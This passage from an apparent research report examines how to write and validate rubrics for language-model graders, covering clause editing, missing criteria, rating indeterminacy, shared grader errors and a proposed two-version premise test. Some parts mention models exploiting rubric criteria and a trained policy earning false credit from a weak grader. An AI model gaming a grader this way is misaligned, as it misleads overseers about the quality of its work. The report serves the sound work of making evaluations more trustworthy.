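The original rubric did best on three of the four tasks. On the biology questions, judging an expert's items separately gave the lowest average error, but most of the advantage came from one small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two largest models did slightly worse when judging the items separately.

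These results don't show that detail itself makes grading worse. On the harmful-request task, four of the five models had errors of 43.6% or 43.7% with the expanded rubric. Such close agreement is unlikely to be chance, so that rubric may have had one serious fault, such as a misleading scoring scale. Expanding the rubric made little difference on essays. All the models are also fairly old.

A simpler reason to expect little from model-written detail is that the expanding model had the original rubric and some sample questions, but no record of how the experts had interpreted the criteria. It could make the rubric longer and more definite, but it had to guess where the rubric was ambiguous. An example scored by a person, by contrast, contains evidence of what people meant. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics* (2025) cites earlier work in which more detailed rubrics didn't always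 improve a model's essay scoring and removing some items helped.

### Clarifying the clauses that graders dispute

A more selective approach is to rewrite only the ambiguous clauses. Disagreement between graders is a natural way to find them, and collecting it from models requires no human labels. Han and Kim tested this approach with a control that most studies of rubric edits lack.

Their five graders were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They used three datasets with human judgments: SummEval, in which experts rated news summaries; the physician verdicts from HealthBench; and USR, in which people rated replies in a conversation. The procedure had four steps:

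1. A model split each rubric into clauses, 75 in total.
2. The five graders applied every clause to a fifth of the data.
3. For each quality being rated, the software selected the clauses with the most disagreement, up to half of them and never more than five.
4. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote each selected clause once. It saw the answers that had divided the graders and their reasons. Where possible, it also added examples that all five graders had passed or failed.

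In the control, the same model followed the same instructions to edit clauses chosen at random from the rest. Without this control, an improvement could be due to adding words and examples to any clauses. Each version changed 23 clauses, and the graders then scored the remaining data. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance.

| Dataset | Change in alpha from original rubric | Alpha compared with control edits | Change in agreement with people from original rubric |
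|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

On SummEval, editing the disputed clauses made the graders more consistent, raising Krippendorff's alpha by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Edits to other clauses had little effect. Agreement with the experts, measured by Kendall's tau, didn't detectably change. The interval for that difference runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so the data are consistent with a small benefit but not a large one. None of the changes on the other two datasets met the study's criteria for an effect.

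Suppose five graders using the fever rubric split over "says when to seek urgent care", and an editor who has never spoken to the physicians rewrites the clause to accept any advice to get help. The graders now agree, but if the physicians wanted specific warning signs, the graders agree on the wrong reading, and the higher alpha makes the mistake harder to notice. The editor could equally have picked the right reading, so across many clauses the gains and losses may roughly cancel out.

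Some features of the experiment could have hidden a benefit from the edits. On HealthBench, the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the cases, so a big improvement on those would barely change the total. On SummEval, presenting the rubric as a list of clauses lowered agreement with the experts from 0.501 to 0.480, and the edits then raised it to 0.494. The edits may therefore have partly made up for a worse format. Neither change in agreement is large enough to rule out chance.

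On all three datasets, graders agreed with people more after edits to random clauses (the control) than after edits to disputed ones, though every confidence interval included zero. Random clauses also received more examples (16 of 23, against 12 of 23), which might account for a small difference. These results give no reason to expect that resolving model disagreements without human input will bring graders closer to people.

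Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find the ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. They didn't test this combination, but it supplies the information that their editor lacked.

One of the study's examples also shows the limits of rewriting. A HealthBench criterion passes only answers that do not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer made up of questions should fail, then returned "true". The criterion explicitly requires "false" if either of its two steps fails, so no premise was missing and the grader made a mistake, although the study treats the case as an ambiguity in how a negative criterion maps onto a verdict. A simpler criterion, such as "asks the user for more information" with a negative weight, might prevent the mistake, but it wouldn't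 make the rubric more explicit.

### Searching for missing criteria

Disagreement between graders can't reveal a missing criterion, because they have nothing to disagree about. *Rubricon* looks for missing criteria in four steps. The first takes useful items from alternative drafts of the rubric. The second breaks the prompt into separate requirements and checks that the rubric covers each one, much like Snorkel AI's test for missing criteria.

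The other two steps test the rubric on new answers. In *negative probing*, a model writes a deliberately bad answer whose faults the rubric may not cover. A reviewer model that hasn't seen the rubric lists the faults, and any the rubric doesn't cover become new criteria. In *completeness probing*, a model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion, and the reviewer looks for what is still missing.

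The researchers measured how closely the resulting scores ranked answers from eight models in the same order as expert-written rubrics, averaged over four benchmarks:

| After this step | Average number of criteria | Rank correlation with expert rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the best draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Borrowing from other drafts | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Checking the prompt's requirements | 24.6 | 0.362 |
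| Probing with bad answers | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Probing for completeness | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Removing misleading criteria | 26.7 | 0.408 |

Checking the prompt added nothing on average, perhaps because the draft rubrics already covered most of what users had asked for. Probing the drafts with answers helped more, possibly because the important omissions are mistakes that nobody would think to mention in a prompt. Someone rereading the parent's question about fever may never think of leftover antibiotics, but the omission is obvious once an answer recommends them and still scores 1.0.

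The last step is also relevant to hidden premises because it removes criteria that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy, and criteria that a weaker model's answers pass clearly more often than a stronger model's. The original urgent-care criterion might well fail the first check, since a lenient grader would accept "act if he gets worse".

These gains are modest. A second round raised the correlation to 0.428, which still leaves the generated rubrics far from the experts' rankings. One of the four benchmarks had only 28 tasks but counted for a quarter of the average, so small differences between steps could be noise. On the human preferences from RubricBench, *Rubricon* scored the preferred answer higher in 59.8% of the pairs that its scores clearly separated, barely ahead of the 59.3% for a general-purpose coding agent that wrote rubrics without a prescribed method. The reviewer model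 may also miss the same problems as the model that wrote the rubric, which is a reason to have an expert check some of the probing answers too.

### Authors discover premises while grading

People have a version of the same problem. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, a 2024 study of nine practitioners who were building automatic checks for AI outputs, Shankar and colleagues described *criteria drift*, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but change those criteria as they grade. Some of the criteria depend on the outputs people see, so they can't write them all down in advance.

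The rewritten fever rubric would probably drift too. Suppose an answer tells the parent to call a nurse helpline now and describe her son's symptoms. It fails the most important criterion because it names no warning sign. But it would get the child assessed straight away, and the rubric's author may decide that this is at least as good. She would then have discovered a premise of her own, that the criterion was meant to get a sick child to a clinician in time and listing warning signs was one way to do that.

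Drift is useful while a rubric is still a draft. Patel and colleagues had several models apply their rubrics, then rewrote the criteria on which the models kept reporting low confidence. Researchers at Snorkel AI revised their list of defects after each batch of rubrics and stopped when new batches no longer led to substantial changes.

Once real grading has begun, drift makes scores unfair, because two identical answers can get different scores depending on when the author saw them. An author who revises criteria after seeing the answers may also unintentionally tailor them to a favourite. She can avoid both problems by revising the rubric on one set of answers, then keeping the wording unchanged while grading a different set. If a serious gap appears later, she can change the rubric again, as long as she regrades everything under the new version.

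### The case against spelling everything out

An explicit rubric can be brittle. Under the new fever rubric, a clear 201-word answer loses two points that a rambling 199-word answer keeps. The rule that "if he gets worse" doesn't count makes sense for a parent with no medical training, but may be pointless if the user is a nurse. Every sentence that rules out a bad reading can also rule out a good answer the author didn't foresee, as with the nurse helpline.

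Writing rubrics this way also takes a lot of time. Each *GIM* problem took about 11 hours of expert time, including writing and reviewing the question, though its rubric typically has only six criteria. *ResearchRubrics* took more than 2,800 hours of human work for about 2,500 criteria and their prompts. Even careful wording doesn't make graders equally strict. When five model graders scored the same GIM answers, their average scores differed by up to 8.2 percentage points.

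The most serious objection is that experts know more than they can write down. A paediatrician may see that an answer is dangerous for a reason no rubric mentions, or that it is excellent despite missing a listed item. A rubric that settles everything in advance prevents graders from using that knowledge, so the scores may reflect how well an answer follows the rubric's wording instead of how good the advice is.

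These objections apply to stating every premise, not to stating only those that change verdicts. The author can leave a criterion as it is if all its permitted readings give the same result on realistic answers. The exact meaning of "dose" would change the verdict on few fever answers, whereas the graders disagreed about "when to seek urgent care" on the first answer. The author can often soften hard cut-offs too, for example by giving half credit to answers between 200 and 250 words.

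Selective repair also costs less. In Han and Kim's main evaluation, 129,770 grading requests cost about $237, so having several models apply a draft rubric and flag their disagreements costs little compared with an expert's time. The expert can then concentrate on the disputed clauses and the answers that divided the models. Comparing models won't catch a premise they all share, so it also helps to have the expert grade a few answers without seeing the models' verdicts.

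A rubric can still rely on expert judgment if its author marks where that judgment applies. The last criterion in the fever rubric doesn't define harmful advice, but it names a paediatrician as the judge. A model grader could stand in for the paediatrician only if its verdicts on that criterion matched those of real paediatricians. For the word limit, it would be enough to check that the model counts correctly.

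## How can one check that a grader reads the rubric as intended?

Suppose the author of the fever rubric has rewritten it and wants a model to grade thousands of answers with it. She would normally check the model against people first. Several physicians judge a sample of answers, she merges their verdicts on each answer into one reference label, and she measures how often the model's verdict matches that label. The label is usually the majority verdict for yes-or-no criteria, and often the average, rounded to the nearest level, for scores on a scale.

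The rule for merging human scores can by itself change the result of the check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared graders with human judgments from seven benchmarks. In one of them, a set of essays by English learners called ELLIPSE, 46.8% of the average human scores fell exactly halfway between two levels. One grader scored the essays 0.46 levels too low on average when halves were rounded up, but only 0.004 levels too high when they were rounded down.

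Labels can also measure something other than the criterion. In HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers, people's ratings of correctness correlated at 0.94 with their ratings of overall helpfulness. A program that gave fixed scores regardless of the answer matched 60.0% of the labels in that set, while the three language models in the main comparison matched 39.2% to 54.6%. On another set, a program given only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched 68.1%, about the same as the models. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret unless one also knows how often a program that doesn't use the text of the answers would match the labels.

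### What a merged label hides

A majority vote, even an honest one, loses information when a criterion has two defensible readings. Suppose ten physicians judge whether "act if he gets worse" meets the original criterion, "says when to seek urgent care". Three think only "met" is reasonable, two think only "not met" is, and five think either verdict is defensible.

The form allows each physician only one verdict. If four of the five undecided physicians tick "met", the vote is 7–3 and the label is "met". If only one of them does, the vote is 4–6 and the label is "not met". The label changes even though the physicians' views of the answer are the same in both cases.

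Nobody can reconstruct those views from the votes, because ten physicians with firm opinions could also have split 7–3. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, prove more generally that one can recover the verdicts raters consider reasonable from their single choices only if the task is *fully specified*. A fully specified task tells raters what to do when more than one verdict is reasonable, for example by giving them a "maybe" option with clear instructions.

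Guerdan and colleagues call it *rating indeterminacy* when a rater could reasonably give more than one verdict. They trace it to ambiguity (missing context) and vagueness (instructions that don't fully define a concept). *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* makes the same distinction, which closely matches the one between context premises and meaning premises. A physician who would accept either verdict is in effect reporting that neither is supported.

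### Asking for every reasonable verdict

The alternative is to let raters tick every verdict they consider reasonable. The standard method is called *forced choice*, and the alternative collects *response sets*. Each leads to different measures of agreement. The table applies them to the ten physicians, assuming the 7–3 vote:

| Physicians give | Researchers keep | Result for the fever answer | Typical measure |
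|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | The majority verdict | "Met" | Percent agreement, kappa |
| One verdict | The share choosing each verdict | Met 0.7, not met 0.3 | KL divergence |
| Every reasonable verdict | All verdicts above a cut-off, such as 0.5 | Both | Coverage |
| Every reasonable verdict | The share accepting each verdict | Met 0.8, not met 0.7 | Mean squared error |

The shares in the last row add up to more than 1 because the five undecided physicians count towards both. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the measure in that row. If $h_o$ is the share of people who accept verdict $o$, and $g_o$ is the share of the grader's repeated runs that accept it, the error on one answer is

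$$\sum_o (g_o - h_o)^2$$

and the researcher averages this over all answers.

An invented example shows why the choice of measure matters. Grader A always returns "met" and never accepts "not met". Over ten runs, Grader B accepts only "met" four times, only "not met" once, and either verdict five times. B therefore accepts "met" in 0.9 of its runs and "not met" in 0.6, close to the physicians' shares of 0.8 and 0.7. But when B must pick one verdict, it chooses "not met" in all five runs where it accepts either, so its majority verdict is "not met", by six runs to four.

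| Grader | Matches the majority label? | Error on response sets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.2² + 0.7² = 0.53 |
| B | No | 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 |

Standard validation would select Grader A, which failed to detect that the criterion is open to dispute. Grader B assesses the answer much as the physicians do, except that it breaks ties the other way.

Guerdan and colleagues argue that response sets leave the decision about ties to whoever uses the grader. A moderator may want to block a comment that is toxic under any reasonable reading, while an examiner may want to give a mark only if every reading supports it. If the grader has already broken the tie, neither can make that choice. If the fever rubric's writer wants one verdict for every answer, she should settle the reading in the criterion itself, which is also the first thing Guerdan and colleagues recommend.

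### How far the choice of grader changes

Guerdan and colleagues tested how often this matters on 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance, fluency and factual consistency. They ran commercial models ten times per item, with forced-choice and response-set instructions. In the final version of the study, which covers nine models, standard validation could select a grader that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected using response sets.

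In an earlier version, with eight models, forced-choice agreement on toxicity ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. With response sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to block were 30% less consistent with people's.

The models differed widely in which verdict they chose when they would have accepted either. The study describes this with $\beta$, the probability that a rater who chose the negative verdict would also have accepted the positive one. In the 7–3 vote, one of the three physicians who ticked "not met" would also have accepted "met", so $\beta$ is 1/3. When the models rated the fluency of summaries, their $\beta$ values ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

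The human side of the comparison is weaker because Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate people's response sets from datasets that contained only single choices. They assumed a value of $\beta$ for the human raters, applied it to every item in a task, and repeated the analysis across the range they had measured in models. The 31% is the worst case within that range, and nobody knows which values are realistic for people.

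The test also favours measures based on response sets. Guerdan and colleagues judged each measure by whether the grader it selected would make the same filtering decisions as people, or estimate the same share of toxic or fluent outputs, and they calculated both outcomes from response sets. The results show how much can go wrong for someone who accepts those outcomes as the target, but they don't show that someone who wants one verdict per answer has been choosing bad graders.

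Still, the underlying problem doesn't depend on the simulation, and the remedy is fairly cheap. In the experiments, collecting both kinds of verdict for just 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for everything. Where only single choices exist, Guerdan and colleagues suggest KL divergence, with the human shares as the starting point:

$$\sum_o h_o \log \frac{h_o}{g_o}$$

Here $h_o$ and $g_o$ are the shares of people and of grader runs that chose verdict $o$. This measure heavily penalises a grader that almost never gives a verdict that some people gave. It would penalise Grader A heavily, because Grader A never chose "not met" and three physicians did. In the experiments, the measure did nearly as well as response sets until $\beta$ reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

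### When graders make the same mistakes

Checking a grader against other models is cheaper than collecting human labels, but it can miss misreadings that the models share. Roy and colleagues warn that graders can "agree on a flawed interpretation", and Han and Kim found in an experiment that rewriting disputed clauses could bring models closer together without bringing them closer to people. Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison shows that the overlap in errors can be large.

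Two of the graders were *decision models*, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. The other three were language models that reason before answering: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five received the same criteria for 5,003 judgments. Because the two types of grader work so differently, they might make different mistakes.

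They mostly didn't. The table covers the seven datasets with graded scales and uses a version of kappa that weights large differences more heavily than small ones. The first two columns are averages for Jev and the three language models. The third compares individual human raters with the average of the others.

| Dataset | Graders with each other | Graders with human labels | Human raters with other raters |
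|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single chatbot turns (FED) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Chatbot answers (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies based on facts (USR) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies based on personas (USR) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On every dataset, the graders agreed with each other more than with the human labels, so validating one grader against the others would have overestimated how well it matched people. Some of the gap between the first two columns must come from noisy human labels, because on four datasets the graders matched the labels at least as well as individual raters matched one another (last column). ELLIPSE is the exception, since the raters agreed with one another fairly well there and the graders agreed with them very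 little.

Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven datasets, 84 in all. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these cases, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Graders with similar biases sometimes give the same wrong answer anyway, so the researchers measured how often each model gave that answer on other cases with the same criterion and label. From those rates, they expected 50.3% of the verdicts to match Jev's. For the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of the verdicts matched, compared with an expected 47.9%.

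Many of these cases may not be errors. Of Jev's 72 confident errors in datasets with several raters per item, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. If a criterion has two defensible readings and the raters happened to favour one, four models that all choose the other appear to have made the same mistake. This can't explain the other ten errors, where the raters were unanimous, but ten is a small number.

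The study's tentative explanation is that the raters may have followed conventions left unstated in the graders' rubrics, such as how many mistakes a good essay may contain. The raters had worked from each benchmark's original instructions, while the graders received rubrics the researchers had written. On ELLIPSE, people gave one of the top two levels in 36.3% of cases. Jev and the three language models each did so in at most 4.2%, as one would expect if all four lacked the same convention.

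The Decider's result is a problem for this explanation. It received the same text, but one version matched 51.0% of the ELLIPSE labels exactly, close to the human raters' 51.4%, while the language models matched 14.1% to 29.8%. Rao and Callison-Burch couldn't explain this result. They also list other possible causes of the shared errors, including literal reading, similar training data and a reluctance to give top marks. Rerunning the test with the raters' own instructions, or with example essays for each level, would show whether missing conventions are responsible.

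Whatever the cause, adding more models didn't solve the problem. The median verdict of several graders was never significantly more accurate than the best single grader's, and more expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors.

### Reversing, deleting and padding

Some tests avoid the need for new labels by changing an answer in a way that should change its score. *RubricRobustness* presents a tool that takes answers a grader has already scored and reverses the meaning of statements, removes parts of the answer, or pads it with irrelevant text. The paper tests two widely used grading systems, one for medical questions and one for general ones. Both reliably caught reversed statements but often failed to lower the score for padding.

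Deletion is the most useful of these changes for finding inference premises. If a researcher removes the only sentence about urgent care and the grader still returns "met", the grader must be getting that content from somewhere else, perhaps by inferring it from the dose advice or supplying it from its own medical knowledge. The deleted sentence must be the one that satisfied the criterion, since removing a greeting, for example, should not change the grade.

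A grader's failure to penalise padding is harder to interpret. If no criterion mentions relevance or length, a grader that ignores the extra text is applying the rubric correctly, and the fault lies in the rubric's coverage premise. To tell whether the rubric or the grader is at fault, one can add a criterion such as "contains no text unrelated to the question" and repeat the test. If the padded answer now fails, the rubric was incomplete. If it still passes, the grader has missed something the rubric covers.

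These tests can't detect a consistent but unintended reading. Suppose one grader accepts any advice to seek help, while another requires a specific warning sign. Both would mark the criterion as met by "get help if he has trouble breathing" and as unmet if that sentence were removed, so both would pass the test, even though they disagree about "act if he gets worse". The tests also don't show how a grader would choose between two good answers with different strengths.

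### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

A grader's verdict should depend on the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a small classifier to predict verdicts from the criterion's text, without the question or the answer. The verdicts came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had graded several small models' answers on HealthBench and ResearchRubrics. After the researchers corrected for the imbalance between "met" and "not met", the classifier scored above the roughly 0.5 that guessing would achieve, and in some cases above 0.8.

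Bagaria and colleagues set too strict a standard when they say that the correct verdict should not be recoverable from the rubric alone, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Almost any answer about a fever will satisfy "mentions the child's temperature", but very few will satisfy "names the maximum daily dose in milligrams per kilogram". A classifier that sees only the criteria could learn this even from a perfect grader's verdicts. A better test would train a second classifier on human verdicts for the same answers. If the grader's verdicts were much easier to predict from the criteria than the human ones, that would suggest the grader was relying too little on the answers.

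Differences in difficulty might explain the result, so the researchers also ran two reversal tests. In the first, another small model wrote one answer designed to meet a criterion and one designed to violate it. The grader gave the expected opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, the researchers kept the answers the same and reversed the criterion's meaning. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

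The second test probably makes the grader look worse than it is. Suppose the criterion is "recommends ibuprofen" and the reversed version is "advises against ibuprofen". An answer that doesn't mention ibuprofen fails both, so a careful grader should give the same verdict both times. The first test avoids this problem, provided the second model wrote the answers as instructed. The researchers checked a selection of them, but acknowledge that some may have been faulty.

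These results seem to conflict with *RubricRobustness*, where graders reliably caught reversals. The most likely reason is that Qwen2.5-7B is small and old by current standards. The tests also differ, since a total score can fall after a reversal even if the grader misses the change on some criteria. We shouldn't assume the low rates are typical of strong current graders, but the method works just as well for testing those graders.

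The rubric-text probe is best at finding a grader that assumes an answer meets a criterion because good answers usually do. It is poor at finding meaning premises. A grader with a very strict idea of "concise" would fail most answers on that criterion, and the probe would detect the low pass rate but not whether the answers were long or the grader was strict. The probe can't detect coverage premises, because a missing criterion has no text to analyse.

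### Auditing a rubric in four parts

Roy and colleagues combine several checks in the PReMISE audit, which treats a rubric and its grader as one measuring instrument. It has four parts:

- *Structure.* Three models vote on whether each criterion tests one thing, is free of contradictions, can be judged from the material available, gives concrete conditions for high and low scores, and has a clear scope.
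- *Reliability.* The audit measures agreement between graders, how often one grader changes its mind when it repeats a comparison, and how stable the scores are when a model paraphrases the criterion.
- *Preference fit.* It checks whether the rubric applies to the prompts it is meant for, and whether it helps a grader predict which answer people preferred.
- *Robustness.* This is the exploit test described earlier, in which one model attacks each criterion and another checks the results.

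Only the third part needs human judgments, and it can use existing preference data. The audit is designed for rubrics that apply to many prompts, but most of its checks would also work on a rubric for a single question.

Roy and colleagues audited rubrics from six methods, and no method did best on all four parts of the audit. Agreement between graders again predicted robustness poorly. The two sets of rubrics with the highest agreement had almost the same alpha (0.58 and 0.56), but exploits succeeded 33% of the time against one and 52% against the other. The set with the lowest agreement (0.32) was the hardest to exploit, at 30%.

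Different parts of the audit can reveal different premises. Asking whether a criterion can be judged from the available material should catch missing context, as when a criterion about dose assumes an age that nobody gave. Paraphrasing a criterion can help reveal premises about what its words mean. If scores change when "says when to seek urgent care" becomes "explains the circumstances that call for urgent care", the grader's reading depends on details of wording that the rubric's author probably didn't intend to matter. But paraphrasing won't expose an unintended reading that the grader applies to every version, because the scores will stay the same.

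The robustness check can miss coverage premises because it looks for exploits of one criterion at a time. An answer that lists excellent warning signs but also recommends leftover antibiotics really does meet the urgent-care criterion, so it wouldn't count as an exploit. Trade-off premises show up only indirectly, through preference fit. If a rubric predicts people's choices badly, the cause might be its weights, its criteria, or the grader's reading of those criteria.

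The audit also relies heavily on models to detect problems, and they may share the grader's premises. When people reviewed the exploits the checking model had confirmed, a majority of three annotators agreed with 72.7% of them. The rest may reflect mistakes by the model, or criteria whose intent was open to dispute.

### Testing two versions of a suspected premise

None of these methods directly shows which reading a grader has adopted. This report proposes adding a simple test in which the grader scores the same answers under two versions of the vague criterion, each stating a different reading explicitly. The test has a precedent in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, whose experiments went in the opposite direction, making selected criteria vaguer while keeping their topic and leaving the rest of the rubric unchanged.

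For the original urgent-care criterion, Version A could specify that any advice to get help if the child gets worse is enough. Version B could require at least one specific warning sign. The grader scores every answer three times, once with the original wording and once with each version. Let $v_0(a)$, $v_A(a)$ and $v_B(a)$ be its verdicts on answer $a$, and let $D$ be the set of answers on which $v_A$ and $v_B$ differ. These are the answers whose verdict depends on the premise. The grader's tendency to follow Version A is

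$$\frac{\text{number of answers in } D \text{ where } v_0(a) = v_A(a)}{\text{number of answers in } D}$$

Suppose a grader scores 200 answers. It passes 150 under Version A, and 90 of those also pass under Version B. No answer passes only under B. The 60 that pass only under A depend on the premise. With the original wording, the grader passes 48 of these 60, so it follows the lenient reading 80% of the time. Physicians using the original wording pass only 15 of them, or 25%.

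| Wording and grader | Answers passed |
|---|---|
| Version A, model | 150 |
| Version B, model | 90 |
| Original, model | 90 + 48 = 138 |
| Original, physicians | 90 + 15 = 105 |

If the model and the physicians agree on the other 140 answers, the model's pass rate is 16.5 percentage points too high (33/200) because of an identifiable difference in how they read the rubric. The author can fix this by adopting Version B. The physicians had to judge only 60 answers instead of 200, though they should also judge a small sample of the other 140 to check that they agree with the model there.

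The test works for other kinds of premise too. For a context premise, one version could assume a parent and the other a nurse. For a coverage premise, one version could include the criterion about leftover antibiotics and the other omit it. A trade-off premise needs no extra grading, since the author can recalculate the scores with a second set of weights.

Some verdicts will change between versions at random. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated 82 judgments with GPT-5.6 Luna, it gave the same verdict on 71. At that rate, about 27 of 200 verdicts would change with identical wording, though yes-or-no verdicts may well be steadier than the graded scales used in those judgments. The author should run each version twice and also try a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. If either changes nearly as many verdicts as switching from A to B does, the test has measured noise or sensitivity to wording.

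A grader may also misapply an explicit version, so someone should check a few verdicts under each such version. The test can examine only premises that somebody already suspects. Physicians who tick both verdicts can help identify these premises, especially if the form asks why they ticked both.

### A short validation procedure

These checks complement one another, and the cheap ones can come first. For a rubric like the fever example, a reasonable order would be:

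1. Write down the intended reading of each criterion, with one answer that should narrowly pass and one that should narrowly fail. Someone who didn't write the rubric should look for other readings.
2. Run the grader twice on the same answers to measure random changes.
3. For each important criterion, delete the passage that satisfies it and check that the verdict changes. Then add irrelevant text and a harmful recommendation, and check that the total score falls.
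4. Have a model write the weakest answer that still meets every criterion, as *Rubricon* does. If an expert agrees that it meets them all but considers it a bad answer, the rubric is missing something. If the expert thinks it fails a criterion that the grader passed, the two are reading that criterion differently.
5. Ask several experts to judge about 100 answers that the author didn't use while writing the rubric. They should mark the verdict they would choose and every verdict they consider reasonable, with a reason whenever they accept more than one.
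6. Compare the grader with the experts on each criterion separately. Report false credit and missed credit, the experts' agreement with one another, and the score of a program that ignores the answers.
7. Test two explicit versions of any premise that the earlier steps have made doubtful. Adopt the version that the experts support, or report the scores under both if they can't agree.
8. After any change to the rubric, check the new wording on a fresh set of answers.

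The sample of 100 comes from Guerdan and colleagues' experiments and is only a starting point. If a criterion applies to only ten of those answers, the sample can reveal a gross misreading but can't measure a small bias, so the author should collect more examples for any heavily weighted criterion.

A grader that passes needs to be rechecked later. Companies can update a model without changing its name, and the answers a grader scores change when its scores are the reward in training. In the Scale AI experiments, the weak grader's false credits made up a growing share of its new credits as training continued, so a check on the untrained model's answers would have understated the problem. Experts should periodically judge a fresh sample of answers during training, concentrating on the criteria whose pass rates have risen fastest.
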